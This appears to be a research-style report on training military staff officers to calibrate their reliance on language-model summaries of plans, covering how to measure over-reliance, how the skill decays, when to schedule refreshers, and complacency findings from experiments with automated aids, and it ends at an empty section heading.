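# Durability and transfer of reliance training across tasks and AI model updates

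## Calibrated reliance and the ways training in it can fail

Reliance training teaches people when to act on an AI system's output and when to check or reject it. Military staffs need this training because they now use large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to help them plan, and these models' mistakes read as fluently as their correct answers. Students may judge a model's output much better at the end of a course than at the start, but that improvement may not last for months, carry over to other work, or persist after the developer replaces the model.

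Suppose a staff officer in a brigade headquarters trains on model-written summaries of courses of action, the candidate plans that a staff draws up and compares before the commander picks one. She learns that the model reports the main text of a plan well but tends to omit conditions in the annexes, so she should open the annexes before accepting a summary. Seven months later she is on an operation, where the screen looks the same but a newer model writes the summaries. One summary describes a plan to send tanks over a bridge but omits that engineers must reinforce the bridge first. She accepts the summary, and the column has to stop at the river.

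### What the models do for a staff, and what the training consists of

Language models take over much of the reading and writing in a headquarters, including searching for information, summarising reports, drafting orders, comparing alternatives and building briefings (Reid, 2026, *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*). GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for such tools, has offered a version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified work since August 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). Some proposals would give AI a larger role in planning. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) mentions AI-enabled wargaming platforms that would help a staff evaluate courses of action within the Military Decision Making Process, the US Army's step-by-step planning method.

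The officer saves time by reading the model's summary instead of the full documents. This also makes a missing condition hard to notice, since nothing in the summary marks the gap. Checking every line against the source would catch the omission, but the officer would lose the time she had saved. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) warns that the growing capability of AI in operational planning should not lead to uncritical reliance. Few staff officers would disagree, but it is hard to decide which outputs are worth the time to check.

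Training for that decision usually combines briefings, practice and feedback. A briefing describes the system's error profile: which kinds of question it gets wrong, how often, and what the errors look like. It may also teach error cues, which are features of a question or answer that help users predict when this particular system is likely to be wrong, such as a condition that appears in an annex. Or the course may teach a checking habit, a routine for verifying outputs that doesn't require knowing the system's error profile, such as checking every claim that would lead to troop movements against its source.

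In practice sessions, instructors plant errors in some of the outputs so that they know the right answer in each case. The experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) used a cycle that a classroom could copy. The user decides alone, sees the AI's answer and its stated confidence, makes a final decision, and then learns the right answer. In operations, staffs seldom learn the right answer. They may never find out whether a course of action they discarded would have worked, so they have little chance to correct what they learned in the classroom.

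Augier and Porchia write in *AI in Military Education* that the US military's schools have a role in preparing a force that can use AI responsibly. Reid says commanders are also responsible, and that they should decide where human judgment must guard against flawed output, then train and assess soldiers accordingly.

### Trust, reliance and the four possible outcomes

Reliance means acting on a system's output, and it is distinct from trust, which is an attitude toward the system. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to reliance only when circumstances allow. An operator may trust a tool and still not use it because there is no time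 to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

People may also accept advice despite reservations about the system, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that someone with little trust in a system may have to rely on it anyway, as would an officer whose commander wants the summary by six o'clock. A questionnaire in which students say they have become more sceptical is therefore weak evidence about what advice they will accept at work.

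Calibrated reliance means accepting outputs that are right and checking or rejecting those that are wrong. An accurate overall impression of the model is not enough, because an officer may correctly believe that it is right four times in five and still have no idea which outputs are wrong. Lee and See name two kinds of specificity that describe what she lacks, although they apply the terms to trust. With high functional specificity, a person's trust differs between the parts of a system according to what each part can do, so she might trust the model's summaries of main text but doubt its handling of annexes. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as the system's capability changes from one time or situation to another.

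If an output is either right or wrong, and the officer either accepts or rejects it, four outcomes are possible. The table gives each outcome's name in brackets, taken from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026).

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The officer accepts it** | Calibrated (correct adherence) | Over-reliance (detrimental adherence) |
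| **The officer rejects it** | Under-reliance (detrimental overriding) | Calibrated (corrective overriding) |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that the officer accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right outputs that she rejects. A single accuracy score combines the two and can hide differences between officers. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are right. An officer who accepts everything handles 80 cases correctly. A colleague who rejects 10 of the 20 wrong outputs and 10 of the 80 right ones also handles 80 correctly, but her over-reliance is 50%, while the first officer's is 100%. The two kinds of mistake also differ in their consequences. Rejecting a right output may waste twenty minutes, while accepting a wrong one may leave tanks stuck at a river.

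The table records only the final decision in each case. An officer who checks a wrong summary, finds the error and discards the summary is counted as rejecting it. If she checks a correct summary and then uses it, she is counted as accepting it, and the time she spent checking is left out. Two courses could therefore produce identical tables even if one of them doubled the hours officers spent on each plan.

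The scheme is even harder to apply to language models. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the models' outputs can be partly correct. A course-of-action summary may contain thirty sound statements but omit one condition the plan depends on. The table remains usable if each claim is scored separately and a missing condition counts as an error, though someone then has to decide which claims matter.

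Researchers also disagree about which cases to count. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, every accepted wrong output is over-reliance. Under a rival view, a case does not count if the user had already reached the same wrong answer alone, because the AI did not change her mind. There is a fair argument for this, since a user can accept right answers and reject wrong ones just because her own judgment happens to be correct, even if she can't tell good advice from bad. Srinivasan and Thomason likewise count only cases in which the user's first decision differed from the AI's. Because the two methods count different cases, their percentages are not interchangeable. An officer who opens a summary before reading the plan has no first decision to record, so the traditional count fits her work better.

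### Measuring what remains and what carries over

Retention is how much of a training gain remains after a stated interval. Transfer is how much of it appears on a task, system or setting that was not part of the training. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a review of research on human performance, draws the line in much the same way and adds that retention is strictly a special case of transfer, since the later occasion never matches the training exactly. Both measures take the form of a share:

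retention = (gain at the later test) ÷ (gain at the end of the course)

transfer = (gain on the new task, system or setting) ÷ (gain on the trained one)

The gain from training is the difference between how often untrained and trained officers accept wrong outputs. Suppose untrained officers accept 60% of wrong outputs and officers fresh from the course accept 30%, a gain of 30 percentage points. If the same trained officers accept 45% six months later, the gain has shrunk to 15 points, so they have retained half of it.

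Transfer can be measured by giving officers who have just finished the course a kind of plan it never covered. If untrained officers accept 50% of the wrong outputs on this new task and trained officers accept 40%, the gain is 10 points, and a third of the training's benefit has transferred. Transfer is negative if trained officers do worse than untrained ones, for example by accepting 55%, perhaps because they feel safe once they have checked where they learned to look.

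Older military work uses a different denominator. In *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a guide for the US Air Force, Payne (1982) calculates the saving as a percentage of the untrained group's figure. If student pilots without simulator practice need 10 hours in the aircraft to reach a standard and those with it need 5, transfer is 50%. For the officers after six months, this formula gives 15 divided by 60, or 25%, whereas the share of the gain is 50%. Both percentages are correct, so readers need to know the denominators before comparing transfer figures from different reports. Payne also describes a ratio that divides the saving by the time spent in the simulator, which is useful to a commander with few days available for training.

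For all these figures, the untrained group should take the later test as well, because officers without the course also learn from six months of using the model. If they now accept only 50% of wrong outputs, the remaining gain in the example is 5 points and retention is a sixth. Under-reliance should also be reported alongside over-reliance. A course could cut over-reliance from 60% to 30% by making its students suspicious of everything, so that they reject 35% of right outputs instead of 10%. If 80 of every hundred outputs are right, they would catch 6 more errors but reject 20 more right outputs, which would be undesirable even if the effect lasted for years.

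End-of-course scores are too often used in place of these measures. The National Research Council calls performance during training "a highly imperfect index" of the learning that will survive a period of disuse. It expects this to be a particular problem in the armed forces, where the people who run the initial training are not the ones who maintain the skill afterward, and so do not see how their students later perform.

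### Five failures behind one incident

The log of the bridge incident will show that the officer accepted a wrong summary. At least five histories fit that entry.

After seven months without practice, she may have forgotten the lesson that annexes are the weak point. If so, she would say she doesn't remember if anyone asked, and the right remedy is a refresher, meaning a short retraining or test that restores a faded skill.

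Or she remembers the rule but has stopped following it. She has used the model every day, the annexes have matched the summary a hundred times in a row, and opening them now feels like a formality. This is complacency, which means checking a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, typically after long reliable service. Repeating the rule achieves little, because she already knows it. Her unit would do better to insert known errors into daily work and tell her which ones she missed, or to require someone to sign for the check.

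Perhaps she never learned to apply the lesson to this kind of plan. Every example in the course was the defence of a town, and she still opens the annexes whenever she reads a defensive plan, but she did not see a river crossing as the same problem. She needs practice on several kinds of plan so that she learns to apply the rule to summaries in general.

She may have skipped the check, which she makes on any ordinary day, because she had slept three hours and had eleven minutes before the briefing. Further instruction about the model would not give her more time. Practicing the check under time pressure might help, as might a shorter check or a second officer who does the checking while she prepares the briefing.

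In the last history, the condition about the bridge was in the main text instead. The officer checked the annexes as the course had taught her, found everything in order and accepted the summary. But the newer model handles annexes well and drops conditions from the main text. She remembered the lesson, applied it diligently and stayed composed, but the lesson was no longer true. A refresher in the old course would do harm, since it would make her more confident in checking the wrong pages. Somebody has to test the new model and tell her what has changed, unless she has a checking habit that works on either version.

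Retention and transfer figures alone are not enough to identify why reliance training failed. Forgetting and complacency both show up as poor retention, while an unfamiliar plan, too little sleep and a new model can all show up as poor transfer. Retests that change one condition at a time are better at separating these causes.

| What went wrong | A retest that would expose it |
|---|---|
| She forgot the lesson | She misses the error in an announced, unhurried test with the old model and a familiar kind of plan |
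| Long use wore the lesson away | She passes the announced test but misses an error planted in her daily work |
| The lesson did not reach the new task | She catches the error in a defensive plan and misses it in a river crossing |
| She did not apply it under stress | She catches the error at leisure and misses it against the clock |
| The lesson is no longer true | She catches the old model's errors and misses the new model's |

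Real cases will often mix these causes. A tired officer who half remembers a rule may fail where either weakness alone would have done no harm, and the retests will then indicate two remedies. An outdated lesson can also cause errors in the lower left cell of the first table. If the new model no longer loses conditions from annexes, an officer who still distrusts every summary of an annexed plan will send back sound work. This error doesn't leave a column stopped at a river, so there may be no incident to investigate.

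## How trained judgment fades without use, and when to refresh it

Skill decay is the loss of a skill through non-use, unlike complacency, which develops while people are using a system. It is one possible explanation for the bridge incident. Scheduling refreshers requires an estimate of how much of the course an officer will retain after a given gap. Most of the available figures come from physical skills such as typing, resuscitation and surgery, so they can't be applied directly to a staff officer reading a summary.

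### The average rate of loss

The best-known estimate comes from Arthur and colleagues (1998), who pooled 189 data points from 53 articles that tested people before and after a period without practice. They measured the loss as d, the change in average performance divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores spread). The loss grew from d = -0.01 right after training to about -1.4 after more than a year. A loss that large would move a person from average to about the 8th percentile of the group's scores at the end of the course. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) summarises these results.

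Arthur and colleagues also found that performance declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones (-1.15 against -0.75) and that accuracy fell more than speed (-1.02 against -0.33). Both results are discouraging for reliance training, because judging a summary is a cognitive task and over-reliance is a measure of accuracy.

The loss does not grow steadily between the two end points. Tatel tabulates a loss of about 1.0 within the first week, 1.5 in the second week, only 0.65 at one to three months, and 1.27 beyond a year, though the last figure is based on three data points. About half of the data points came from gaps of a week or less. Some tasks also had little to do with work, such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people may well forget in days.

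*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a later and much larger meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It treats the length of the gap as a continuous variable, whereas Arthur and colleagues sorted gaps into broad bands. Losses grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and by 0.06 for speed and for measures that mix the two. The review also compares these losses with the gains from training, which is more useful to a training manager. Half the gain was lost after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures.

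The newer work changes the estimates for the first weeks most. Tatel, whose dissertation draws on nearly the same reports, applied the 1998 method to studies of motor skills published by that year. Accuracy fell by only 0.13 in the first week, whereas Arthur and colleagues had found a loss of about 1.0 across all skills. After more than a year, the loss was 2.5, larger than theirs. A good test result a week after a course may therefore be a poor guide to performance months later.

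Even these figures may understate the loss. In 378 of the dissertation's 1,352 comparisons, people performed better after the gap than before it. Many of those gaps were short enough for learning to continue, but Tatel also suspects that people relearn during the test itself. Someone who misses the first golf putt badly and holes the next nine gets a good average score. A delayed test of reliance should therefore report the first few items separately, because the officer returning from seven months elsewhere may get a wrong summary on her first morning.

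### Why a motor skill is an imperfect guide

Tatel included only tasks with a non-verbal motor component, which excluded reciting a procedure and answering multiple-choice questions. Accepting or rejecting a summary has no such component. The officer has to recall a fact about the model, notice that it matters for the plan in front of her, and decide to spend ten minutes on the annexes. She could lose any one of these skills and keep the other two.

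We cannot tell from the motor studies how fast she will forget. The 1998 comparison suggests that her judgment will fade faster than a surgeon's stitching, but its cognitive tasks included the nonsense syllables, and Tatel found that accuracy held up better over time on real-world tasks than on artificial ones. Performance also tended to hold up better on complex tasks than on simple ones. Reading a plan is both realistic and complex, so her judgment may last longer than the comparison suggests.

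### What bias training shows about judgment

A closer comparison is training against cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment such as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. Like reliance training, this training teaches people to question an answer that seems right.

*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) reviewed studies that tested the effects of bias training after at least two weeks. Only 12 of the 52 articles screened qualified, and only one of those tested transfer to real behaviour outside the training. Eleven of the 12 used games or videos, often aimed at the same few biases. Most found that the benefit of games lasted, in some cases for up to 12 weeks, the longest interval tested. The reviewers still concluded that the evidence was insufficient to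 show that such training substantially improves real decisions, and called for studies lasting at least a year.

One of the 12 articles gives enough detail to calculate retention. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with adults recruited in Pittsburgh, who either played an educational computer game for about an hour or watched a half-hour video. The game made players commit each bias, then gave them practice and feedback on how biased they had been, whereas the video only explained the biases and suggested remedies. In the first experiment, players cut their bias by 46% immediately and by 35% eight weeks later, so they kept about three quarters of the gain. Video viewers cut theirs by only 19% at first, but by 20% at eight weeks. The second experiment targeted other biases and retested people after 12 weeks. The reduction in bias shrank from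 32% to 24% for players and from 26% to 19% for viewers, so both groups kept about three quarters of the gain.

Participants also took a test on recognising the biases and telling them apart, and this knowledge faded faster. In the first experiment, the video group scored 35 out of 100 before training, 69 right after it and 51 eight weeks later. They kept less than half of that gain but all of their reduction in bias. The other three groups showed the same gap, but it was smaller. Quizzing graduates of a reliance course on the model's weak points could therefore give a misleading picture of how they will treat its outputs.

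The three-quarters figure is uncertain, partly because about a fifth of those who finished the laboratory session did not complete the follow-up. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the later improvement may have come from taking the same kind of test three times. Korteling and colleagues describe another study in which people who had watched an unrelated video were less biased eight weeks later than right after watching it.

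The initial gain may also be smaller in ordinary teaching. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials in educational settings. Training reduced bias by g = 0.26 compared with control groups (g is a measure similar to d). All the studies had an unclear or high risk of bias in their methods. Morewedge and colleagues reported effects several times as large, but they compared people with their own earlier scores, so those effects include any improvement from practice at the test.

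Forgetting is hard to study when the initial gain from training is small. By the usual rule for planning experiments, a researcher needs about 230 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.26. If half the effect fades, the follow-up needs about 930 in each group, not counting extra people to cover dropouts.

Research on reliance has barely begun to examine how trained judgment fades without use. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, observes that most studies of AI-assisted decisions test an intervention only in the session that delivers it. The exceptions include studies of repeated legal decisions, chess players using AI feedback and logistics experts working with a planning system, but these all follow people who keep using AI. None tests trained users after six months away, the kind of gap a posting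 cycle creates for staff officers.

### Practice that slows forgetting

How a course spaces its practice sessions can change how quickly its graduates forget. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, in *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks*, analysed 317 experiments and found that the best gap between study sessions grew with the time until the final test. Officers who need to remember a lesson throughout a long deployment should therefore leave more time between sessions than students with an exam in a few days. A course that packs all its practice into one week may still produce better scores at the end of that week.

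That review covers only verbal recall, such as word lists and facts, so it applies to the part of a course that teaches a model's error profile, which is largely a set of facts. The evidence for spacing is weaker for judgment. Cepeda and colleagues cite an earlier review in which more than 80% of studies on verbal information and motor skills showed a benefit from spacing, but only a third of those on intellectual skills such as calculation did. Results from the bias studies are somewhat encouraging. In one that Korteling and colleagues describe, participants who played the game twice, 10 to 12 days apart, did no better on the immediate test than those who played once, and did better only after 12 weeks.

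Overlearning means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard. For example, a school might give an officer another twenty summaries after she has passed. Tatel reports that a 1992 meta-analysis found a moderate benefit for retention (d = 0.63), while the 1998 analysis by Arthur and colleagues found little evidence of one. In the 1998 analysis, 87% of the studies did not contain enough information to tell how far people had overlearned. Tatel suspects that the benefit comes from practising until a skill becomes automatic, which few courses have time for.

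In retrieval practice, people have to recall and use a lesson instead of hearing it again. The motor studies suggest this helps, because accuracy declined more slowly when people had occasional chances to perform during the gap, including earlier retention tests. Regular practice can help even more. *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills* compared trainees who kept practising at home with others who stopped. Both groups had a median error score of 1.3 on a suturing task at the end of training. Six months later, the median was still 1.3 for those who kept practising but had risen to 3.8 for those who stopped.

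For reliance training, the equivalent is a short set of summaries with planted errors, followed by feedback on the errors the officer missed. This would probably refresh the officer's judgment better than repeating the briefing, although nobody has compared the two after a gap of months.

### Calculating when to refresh

Suppose that officers lose half the training gain in six months and that the decay is exponential, meaning that they lose the same fraction of whatever remains in each month. The share left after t months is then

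share of gain left = 0.5^(t ÷ 6)

To find when it reaches 70%, set the left side to 0.7 and solve for t:

t = 6 × log 0.7 ÷ log 0.5 ≈ 3.1 months

In the earlier example, untrained officers accepted 60% of wrong outputs and fresh graduates 30%. Keeping 70% of that 30-point gain means keeping 21 points, so a refresher is due when graduates accept 39% of wrong outputs. Commanders have to choose the threshold based on how much risk they will accept, because memory studies can't determine it. A commander who wants to keep at least 80% of the gain at all times would have to refresh every 1.9 months.

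The same formula gives the return on more frequent refreshers.

| Refresher every | Gain left just before it | Average gain over the cycle | Wrong outputs accepted just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 25% | 54% | 53% |
| 6 months | 50% | 72% | 45% |
| 3 months | 71% | 85% | 39% |
| 1 month | 89% | 94% | 33% |

Moving from one refresher a year to two raises the average by 18 points. Moving from four to twelve raises it by only about 10.

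These figures assume that each refresher restores the whole gain and that forgetting then resumes at the same speed as before. Restoring the whole gain may not take much training. In one of the early studies that Tatel recounts, a psychologist taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years and then retrained for 11 days. Such studies found that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so a refresher can be much shorter than the original course. Forgetting after a refresher is probably slower than these figures assume, if spacing works for judgment as it does for facts.

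### Whether one curve fits

A six-month half-life is close to the average for motor accuracy, and the bias experiments happen to fit it fairly well. It predicts that people keep 73% of their gain after 12 weeks, and Morewedge and colleagues' second experiment implies 74% or 75%. The prediction for eight weeks is 81%, but people trained with the game kept 75% and those trained with the video lost nothing. Four results from two experiments are too few to establish a curve, but they don't rule out a six-month half-life.

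The exponential shape is less certain. Tatel fitted a straight line after trying other shapes. Curved functions fitted the accuracy data better, but Tatel rejected them because they implied that people regain skill at some point without practising. The straight line is also flawed. It predicts that people lose the entire accuracy gain soon after 15 months, and it would then continue below zero. It also begins below 100%, because the fitted model puts part of the loss at the start. For some kinds of measure, the choice of shape considerably changes the refresher date.

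| Measure | Half the gain lost after | 70% left, if decay is exponential | 70% left, on Tatel's straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | 2.5 months |
| Speed | 13 months | 6.7 months | 6.7 months |
| Mixed | 11 months | 5.7 months | 2.5 months |

For mixed measures, the line starts with almost a quarter of the gain already lost and then falls slowly. A planner who knew only the 11-month half-life would schedule the refresher more than three months too late.

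Differences between skills are larger still. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, reports that emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline between four and six months after training, keyhole surgery skills decline after six to eight months, and skill at inserting a dialysis catheter lasts more than a year. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, participants kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors after twelve months. Under Tatel's line, they would have kept only 20% of an accuracy gain. The microsurgery estimate for errors is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% to 92%. The lower end matches a six-month half-life, which would leave 25% after a year.

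In the motor studies, the length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy results. The three-month refresher is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for a skill nobody has measured, but a poor basis for regulating every staff task.

### How the US Army predicts forgetting

The US Army has dealt with this variety by rating each task separately. In *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention*, Rose, Radtke and colleagues (1985) have trainers answer up to ten questions about a task and add up the points for their answers. A low total means that soldiers will forget the task quickly. Tables convert the total into an estimate of how many soldiers will still be able to perform the task after a given time without practice, up to a year. The researchers used field tests of Army troops to develop and check the method. It does not predict how an individual soldier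 will do or measure how critical a task is to the mission.

The researchers gave more points to features they thought protect a task from being forgotten. A job aid so complete that a soldier needs no other help gets 56 points, while a poor one gets 1. A one-step task gets 25 points, and a task of more than ten steps gets none. Tasks also score well if soldiers can tell at each step whether they are doing it correctly, for example because a part will not fit if an earlier step went wrong. A task with no time limit gets 40 points, and one with a limit that soldiers find hard to meet gets none.

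Checking a summary against a plan would score poorly on these questions. Without a job aid, the check may take more than ten steps, only some of them in a fixed order, and you can't tell from the finished summary alone that a condition is missing. With a tight deadline as well, the task could score zero on all six characteristics: the presence and quality of an aid, the number and order of steps, built-in logic and the time limit. An excellent checklist beside the screen would raise the score to 57, because the manual then skips the questions about steps, order and logic. The scoring was built for soldiers' tasks in the 1980s, so the scores indicate only the direction of the effect, not its size. Judging by them, a good checklist may preserve more of the skill than an extra refresher would, as long as it still fits the model in use.

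Rose and colleagues tell trainers to rate tasks as a test would present them rather than as soldiers would perform them on operations. Their predictions therefore concern test performance, and an officer who passes may still skip the check in a busy headquarters.

### Which intervals rest on data

The Army based its predictions for ordinary soldier tasks on field measurements, and some of the intervals for clinical skills are based on repeated tests of clinicians. Neither the measurements nor the tests covered reliance on AI. A rule that staff officers must refresh their reliance training every three months, or every year, would currently be based on analogy with those skills and with bias training.

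A military school could replace the analogy with its own figures in about six months. It would randomly divide a graduating class into two groups, test one after three months and the other after six, and give the same tests to comparable officers who never took the course. Each graduate should take only one delayed test, because taking a test is also practice. Suppose the untrained officers still accept 60% of wrong outputs and the three-month group accepts 40%. The graduates have kept 20 points of their 30-point improvement, or two thirds. If the improvement decays exponentially, its half-life is about five months, and it falls to 70% of its original size after 2.6 months.

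With a class of forty, the six-month group could not show whether the decay is exponential or linear, because the two predictions are too close. Exponential decay predicts that the group accepts 47% of wrong outputs, and a straight line from the end of the course predicts 50%. The school would not need to know which is right, since graduates would cross the 70% mark before three months on either curve.

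## How vigilance erodes while a reliable tool is in use

A refresher timed to a forgetting curve does little for a complacent officer, because she still knows the rule about annexes but has stopped following it. She tends to become more complacent as she keeps using a reliable model.

### What a check costs and what it finds

Suppose that one summary in 200 is wrong and that checking a summary against its annexes takes five minutes. An officer would find one error per 200 checks on average, which takes about 17 hours. At ten summaries a day, that is one error every four working weeks. One officer in ten would spend 38 hours checking about 460 summaries without finding an error.

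Nearly every check confirms that the model was right, and skipping one almost always saves five minutes with no visible harm. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, describe a feedback loop in which correct advice raises people's trust in a system, and they then put less effort into checking it. If nothing bad follows, they reduce the effort again. A second loop works in the other direction, as people who have seen a system fail trust it less and check it more.

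The second loop starts only if the user notices the failure. An officer who no longer opens the annexes won't see that the summary is missing a condition, so the model's errors won't make her more cautious again until one causes trouble that somebody traces back to the summary.

### When checking less is reasonable

Checking everything would also be a mistake. A check is worth making when

(chance the output is wrong) × (chance the check catches the error) × (loss if the error gets through) > cost of the check

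If one summary in 200 is wrong and a five-minute check catches every error, checking breaks even when an error would waste 1,000 minutes of staff time, or about 17 hours. The officer should skip the check on a routine training schedule if an error there would take an hour to fix. She should check the summary of a river crossing, because a column stuck at a river is a far greater loss than 17 hours of one officer's time. If her check catches only half of the errors, the break-even loss doubles to about 33 hours.

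People can cut back on checks quite sensibly. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, asked 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system, most of them with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The students could verify each diagnosis by opening instrument readings. Over time, they opened fewer of the useful but non-essential readings, while still opening more than 90% of those they needed to confirm the diagnosis. The exception was the most complex faults, which they could verify only by also intervening in the system and watching the effect. Students whose aid also carried out repairs often skipped that step.

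The officer doesn't know the error rate, so her decision is harder than the formula implies. If she has checked 100 summaries and found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, the break-even loss is less than three hours, so 100 error-free summaries are weak grounds for giving up the check.

Errors may also cluster. Suppose they all occur in summaries of plans with long annexes, which make up a tenth of the total. One in 20 of those summaries is then wrong, and finding an error among them takes 100 minutes on average instead of 17 hours. An officer who checks only those summaries is using her time well, as long as the pattern holds. Another officer might do the same number of checks, but on whichever summaries arrive on quiet afternoons. She would be complacent about the plans with long annexes, but counting checks would not distinguish her from the first officer.

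### Why attention drifts to other work

Low reward explains only part of the problem. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

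After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing what it had missed than people whose routine varied in reliability. The constant group included people whose routine performed poorly throughout, so steady performance may dull attention even when it is poor. When people only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

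Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the wider research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They also concluded that it affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. In their view, automation bias, which includes following a decision aid's wrong advice, can affect teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions cannot prevent it.

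These conditions are hard to escape in a headquarters, where the officer who reads summaries also answers messages and prepares briefings, and a second reader is probably just as busy. However, the review's conclusion about training is too sweeping. Experiments from Manzey's own laboratory in Berlin, including one published two years later, found that one kind of experience greatly reduced some errors but did not eliminate them.

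### Training with a tool that fails

The Berlin experiments all used versions of the life-support simulation. Students supervised the system while recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and responding to a signal that appeared at random. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm and named the fault. But it could miss a fault, which the student might then not notice either, or name the wrong one, which might lead the student to order the wrong repair.

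*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) summarises an early experiment in which a diagnostic aid gave some students wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that it might fail. The students who had experienced wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system any more closely while the aid was silent.

Bahner and colleagues then tried the other kind of failure with 23 students. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check. For about half of the students, the aid also overlooked two of the ten faults in training. The experimenter gave all the students feedback on how well they had detected faults. In the 100-minute test after training, the aid handled nine faults correctly before its first failure.

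| Failure during the test | Students who were only warned | Students who also experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| The aid overlooks a fault for the first time | 80% miss it | 18% miss it |
| The aid overlooks another fault | 22% miss it | 18% miss it |
| The aid names the wrong fault | About three quarters accept it | About three quarters accept it |

The warning alone did little to prepare students for the first overlooked fault. After that failure, the warned group did almost as well as the group with the special training. But experiencing overlooked faults did not protect students against a wrong diagnosis. The groups were very small (18% is two people), so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

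A larger experiment tested whether seeing an aid give one wrong diagnosis makes people less likely to accept the next. Reichenbach and colleagues first reported it, and Manzey and colleagues later published a fuller account. The 88 students practised with an aid that was always right, though they knew it might fail. For half of them, the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. All the students received a wrong diagnosis at the end, after either 5 or 20 correct ones. Of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before, 9 accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had.

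Among students who worked for the full two hours, those who had seen the early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others, and the difference lasted throughout the session. Their trust fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking as carefully as before. A commander who relied on a trust questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that the lesson was wearing off.

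This experiment gives little support to the idea that complacency grows steadily as a tool keeps giving correct answers. Six of the 44 students who had just seen five correct diagnoses accepted the wrong one that followed, as did five of the 44 who had seen 20. Two hours may be too short for the effect to appear. Manzey and colleagues note that such effects usually develop over months and years in real work, and that it is hard to tell how compressing them into a few hours affects the results.

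Only one experiment of this kind tested people more than a few days after training. Each of its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours on a similar simulation, with an aid that either was fully reliable, tended to name the wrong fault, or tended to overlook faults. A week later, all of them encountered both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. People who had trained with an aid that overlooked faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than overlooked faults did. The groups began the test with different levels of trust, but those differences disappeared during it.

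One week is much shorter than a deployment, or than the 12 weeks over which researchers have followed training against cognitive biases. The results are more useful for deciding what a course should contain. Bahner and colleagues recommend exposing trainees to failures of every main function of a system. A language model that leaves out the condition about the bridge resembles an aid that fails to raise an alarm, since nothing prompts the officer to look. A model that gives the wrong load limit resembles an aid that identifies the wrong fault. If an instructor plants only omissions, officers may remain just as likely to accept a false number.

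### Checking without noticing

In an experiment with 88 students, 11 accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five of them after opening every reading that contradicted it. The researchers stopped the simulation at once and asked them what they had seen. Four of the five could not report the readings correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, although the reading they had opened was much lower.

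In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had also checked everything they needed to. Students who caught the error spent much longer on the readings that didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it went through these readings at their usual speed. The students who missed it seem to have kept checking routinely but stopped paying attention to what the readings showed.

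This makes computer logs and signatures less useful for supervising a staff. A log can show that an officer opened the annex, and a signature can show that she claims to have checked it, but neither shows that she took in the contents. It might be better to require her to write down what she found, such as the bridge's load limit, before she can accept the summary. None of these experiments tested this requirement, and it would make each check take longer.

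### Losing the ability to check

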